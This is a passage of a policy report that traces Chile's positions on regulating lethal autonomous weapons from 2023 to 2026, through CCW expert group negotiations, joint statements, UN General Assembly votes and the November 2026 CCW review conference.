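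At Belén, Chile accepted that the region could promote recommendations in the CCW "and other multilateral forums". A year later it told the Secretary-General that the CCW was the most appropriate framework. This view was common among the 58 submissions, 27 of which treated the CCW as the preferable or appropriate place for the discussion.

The main argument for the CCW is that the military powers take part in it. A treaty without them could still bind its members and stigmatise autonomous weapons, but it would not directly restrain the armies most likely to use those weapons. Argentina noted in its reply to the Secretary-General that the CCW includes the most technologically advanced states and that discussions there have gone on for ten years. The United States told the First Committee that the expert group brings together diplomatic, military, legal and technical specialists. China warned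 that starting again elsewhere could widen disagreements and undo what states had already agreed.

By 2024 the expert group in Geneva also had a new mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, which Cuba hoped would "produce tangible results". This gave a government that wanted a treaty that included the major powers a reason to see what the group could produce.

The argument against the CCW is that one of those powers can block a treaty there. In a statement to the First Committee in November 2023, Russia called the expert group the "only and best forum", insisted on consensus, and opposed any legally binding instrument. Unless Russia changed its position or chose not to block the others, the CCW could not produce the treaty Chile wanted. The United States did not rule out a treaty permanently, but it opposed both starting negotiations at that time and creating a parallel process.

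The General Assembly decides by vote and has almost every state as a member, whereas many countries have never joined the CCW. The Secretary-General also noted that the Assembly can consider autonomous weapons alongside other questions of peace and security. That breadth matters because the weapons could be used outside armed conflict, such as in policing. Austria considered such uses highly likely, and human rights law governs them. Costa Rica wanted an open mandate within the UN framework to begin negotiations. Brazil supported continued talks in the CCW but wanted states to consider every option. But the Assembly cannot force any state to join a treaty, so moving negotiations there would remove Russia's veto without securing its participation.

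Chile's preference does not contradict the communiqué, which left the choice of forum open. Chile also voted for resolution 78/241, which Russia voted against because it believed the resolution was intended to move the subject to the UN. Chile's vote suggests that it did not reject other forums.

Chile's preference for the CCW is harder to reconcile with the demand for urgency. Chile had been asking for a negotiating mandate in Geneva since 2018 without getting one, and in 2024 it still recommended a forum where a declared opponent of any treaty had a veto. That is defensible if Chile thought a treaty with the major powers was worth waiting for, but the word "urgent" was meant to convey that waiting does harm. The two positions would actually conflict if the CCW failed again and Chile then resisted negotiations elsewhere, but there is no sign that Chile resisted them in 2023 or 2024.

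In October 2023, the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Austria endorsed that deadline in its submission. The joint submission that Chile signed sets no deadline, and the summary of Chile's own reply mentions neither a deadline nor an alternative if the CCW remained blocked.

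## Chile's positions in 2025 and 2026

### The rolling text

The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC wanted a treaty by 2026, which was also the year the expert group's mandate ended. In November 2023 the CCW's parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, repeated that wording when its last session opened on 31 August 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The instrument could be a protocol or only a declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same text.

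In den Bosch proposed that text in 2024, drawing on what states had already suggested, and revised it as the talks went on, so it became known as the rolling text. It follows the two-tier approach. States would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and restrict the design and use of the rest. When he presented the final version in September 2026, in den Bosch listed its other main parts, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript:

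- a description of which weapons count as LAWS;
- a requirement of human judgement and control, with details of how people exercise it;
- measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, underpinned by a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The communiqué's standard was meaningful human control, while the rolling text's was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Neither phrase sets a threshold, but "meaningful" suggests a minimum that people must keep in every case, while "context-appropriate" suggests that the right amount of control depends on the target, the place and the length of the operation. The new phrase is also closer to US military policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

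An army using the loitering munition described earlier could argue that choosing an empty square of farmland and a forty-minute limit is enough control in that context, even if nobody watches the video link. A government that insisted on meaningful human control would have a better case for requiring someone to watch it. But the rolling text, unlike the communiqué, sets out how people exercise control, so it gives negotiators more detail to work from.

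The rolling text was also weaker on predictability than Chile's proposals. In 2024 Chile wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. By early 2026, some participants were complaining that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had been dropped from the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The requirement to understand expected effects is easier to meet, because a unit that knows its munition's error rate could claim to meet it.

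The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria told the other parties that the outcome was "quite below our expectations", because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had been removed. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, likewise described a text that defined the weapons but weakened control over them. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries, the whole membership of the CCW, backed the report. That includes Chile, but joining a consensus shows little about what Chile thought of the final version.

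### The joint statements

Chile's clearest support for the rolling text came a year earlier, when the draft was probably stronger. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 39 CCW parties, including Chile, and three observer states. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), they called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to move towards negotiations within the CCW. They were willing to keep improving the text until the mandate ended and wanted to leave any remaining disagreements to the negotiations.

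Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted almost the same text as a working paper to the annual meeting of the parties that November, on behalf of a group of 42 parties and two observers that again included Chile. Both documents are group texts, and neither shows what Chile contributed to the wording.

The signatories of the 2025 statement cited the need for "urgent action", as the states at Belén had. But they referred only to "an instrument", the mandate's neutral term, and did not ask for a legally binding one. Chile had stressed this difference in 2020, so the omission of "legally binding" could be a retreat. A government could sign the statement and later settle for a non-binding declaration without contradicting itself.

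The coalition's membership suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that insisting on a binding instrument would probably have led some states not to sign. France and Germany both signed, though they had preferred a political declaration in 2018. Stop Killer Robots noted that the coalition included both states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons and countries that these weapons could harm most. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), some governments that supported negotiating on this text had not yet explicitly supported a binding instrument.

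The signatories also pointed out that the text took the CCW's existing protocols, which are binding, as an example. Chile did not abandon its demand for a binding instrument, which its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported in its 2026 report on humanitarian law. The omission of that demand therefore looks more like a concession to win a wider coalition than a change of policy. Even so, no 2025 text has been found in which Chile itself asked for a binding instrument.

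Brazil delivered an updated statement for 47 countries at the group's last session in September 2026. Whether Chile was one of them is unconfirmed. Its earlier signatures do not show that it joined, because only 43 of the 72 states that had already backed negotiations on the text joined the update. The other four countries were new supporters.

Chile is in the wider group of 76 states that Automated Decision Research counted as supporting negotiations on this basis, since the total includes every state that signed in 2025. Seventy of the 76 are CCW parties, more than the 65 whose agreement would trigger a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention, but they had not formally asked for one.

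Chile was less visible in the drafting. Automated Decision Research counted 26 states that spoke five or more times at the March 2026 session and named 25 of them, including Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Mexico and Panama but not Chile. Several other states in the region were keeping the Belén promise of active participation more publicly, though a count of speeches is a rough measure because delegations can also influence a text in private consultations.

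### Chile's own statements in 2025

Chile made its own statement in April 2025 at the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament and make recommendations. In Chile's *Sesión Sustantiva Comisión de Desarme* (2025), its delegate said that states should weigh the effects of emerging technologies "with urgency and responsibility", and cited autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence as challenges for regulation and for compliance with humanitarian law. Chile proposed more cooperation and exchange of information, leading to "global governance" of these technologies and "effective human control" over their use.

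The speech does not call for a treaty, and global governance could mean anything from a protocol to voluntary standards. The omission is weak evidence of a change in Chile's position, because only two paragraphs were about autonomous weapons and the speech dealt mostly with nuclear weapons, the Commission's own work and the effects of conflict on women and girls.

Chile also complained that the UN's disarmament bodies were working under "the most extreme version of the consensus rule" and had lost sight of their purpose of building broad agreement. The same objection applies to the CCW, the forum Chile had recommended for a treaty the year before. But Chile suggested modest reforms, such as reconsidering the length of the Commission's sessions and cycles to help it reach consensus, and did not propose deciding by vote.

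The second statement was a submission to the Secretary-General from Chile's Foreign Ministry, *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*. The ministry wanted a "common understanding" on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence and on the development and use of autonomous weapons. The submission did not mention a treaty, but the General Assembly had asked for views on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, so a detailed position on them would have been outside the scope of the request.

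In the submission, the ministry confirmed that Chile had supported the call to action from The Hague in February 2023 and the "Blueprint for action" from a follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024. Chile backed the non-binding Hague text on military AI in the same month that it endorsed the communiqué's call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. This does not conflict with the communiqué, because the submission does not present voluntary measures as a replacement for a treaty. The ministry did not mention the American declaration, so Chile's position on it remains unconfirmed.

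Chile and Costa Rica had also organised a regional workshop on responsible military AI, held in Chile in June, apparently in 2024. Officials from 13 countries in the region attended, including representatives of Chile's defence ministry and military, and a university centre helped to run it. At Belén, states had promised to continue discussions within the region and to work with academics. The workshop took that form, but it covered military AI in general rather than autonomous weapons specifically.

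### The General Assembly votes

Austria brought a third resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee in 2025. The draft had 21 sponsors on 14 October, and ten more countries joined before the vote. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the final sponsors included Austria, Brazil and Mexico, which had all drafted treaty proposals with Chile. Twelve Latin American and Caribbean countries, including Brazil, sponsored the resolution, but Chile did not. Many countries in the region, including Chile, Brazil and Colombia, had not been sponsors in 2023, but Brazil and Colombia had become sponsors by 2025.

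| Vote | Request to the CCW's parties | For, against, abstaining | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | Work towards completing the elements, with a view to future negotiation | 156, 5, 8 | Vote unconfirmed |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | The same | 164, 6, 7 | Vote unconfirmed |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163, 5, 9 | Did not vote against |

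The second total comes from the UN library's record of resolution 80/57. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents in the 2026 vote as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Chile therefore did not vote no, but it could have voted yes, abstained or missed the vote. A yes is the most likely of these, but that is an inference from the size of the majority and Chile's yes votes in 2023, not a recorded vote.

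The 2026 resolution was the strongest of the series because it called for negotiations to start, while Austria's text a year earlier only looked forward to them. But even a yes vote would not show support for a treaty, because the Assembly again used the neutral phrase "an instrument".

### The change of government

José Antonio Kast, a conservative, succeeded the left-wing president Gabriel Boric on 11 March 2026. Chile made its first treaty proposal under the centre-right president Sebastián Piñera and the 2022 draft with Mexico under Boric. The change of party alone is therefore a poor reason to expect Chile to reverse its position.

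No Chilean statement on autonomous weapons from after March 2026 has been found, and it is unconfirmed whether Chile joined the updated joint statement. The October vote shows only that the new government did not join the United States in opposing negotiations. The foreign ministry's report supporting a binding instrument is dated 2026, but it is unclear whether it was published before or after the handover.

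On 1 May 2026, Chile told the review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that states needed to redouble their efforts on nuclear disarmament (*Intervención “Conferencia de Examen 2026, TNP*, 2026). This suggests that the new government had not dropped Chile's general support for disarmament. It does not show whether the government still wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, a policy it could have let lapse without saying so.

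### Law and practice in Chile

Research for this report found no Chilean law, military doctrine or procurement decision specifically on autonomous weapons. Armed forces often keep doctrine and purchases confidential, so Chile may still have such weapons or plan to buy them. Without this evidence, nobody can check its diplomats' statements against its conduct at home.

In 2025, Chile's Foreign Ministry told the Secretary-General that Chile was discussing a bill to regulate artificial intelligence according to risk. The ministry did not say whether the bill would cover the armed forces. It also described a national AI policy with more than 100 measures planned by 2026, in fields such as education, health, the environment and culture. In the same submission, it urged countries to adopt national strategies and rules for responsible military AI, but it cited no such rules of Chile's own.

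Chile ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1991, and Article 36 of that protocol would require it to review the legality of any new weapon it bought, including an autonomous one. Chile and Mexico's 2022 draft would have made these reviews much stricter for autonomous weapons. It is unconfirmed whether Chile applies any of the draft's tests in its own reviews.

Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Chile has also endorsed a 2022 political declaration on protecting civilians from explosive weapons in populated areas. By endorsing it, Chile committed to developing military policies and practices to avoid using such weapons there. This commitment is consistent with Chile's 2024 advice against using autonomous weapons in towns, because a loitering munition with a warhead is an explosive weapon. However, the commitment is voluntary and would not cover an autonomous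 weapon that fires bullets.

Chile joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and finished clearing its territory in February 2020, having worked on 200 areas and destroyed 179,815 mines. This is good evidence that Chile carries out disarmament obligations once it has accepted them, but it does not show how hard Chile will push other governments to create new ones.

### The November 2026 review conference

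The expert group had recommended that the parties use the CCW's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 in Geneva, to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue. Austria argued that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Russia wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own forms of human control.

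On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a mandate for states to negotiate for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and complete a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold reported that seven countries from different regions had earlier proposed a faster timetable, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. It is unconfirmed whether Chile was among the seven.

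Schialer's plan was close to what Chile had sought. In 2024 Chile had recommended an additional protocol to the CCW, and he proposed negotiating one there by a fixed date. A protocol would also have settled the question of legal force that the joint statements left open.

EFE's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026) reports that observers counted 98 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed legally binding rules on a short timetable. The United States and Russia had already made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

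The talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to hold further discussions to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. They kept roughly the end date that Schialer had proposed but dropped the commitment to a protocol.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that supported new laws told Reuters the deal was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Some observers and former military officials said states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW, as Docherty and Wareham had urged after Belén.

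Chile's statements at the conference are unconfirmed, as is its inclusion among the 98 countries. It did not block the compromise, but neither did the other governments that wanted a treaty. Blocking it would have risked leaving Geneva with no mandate.
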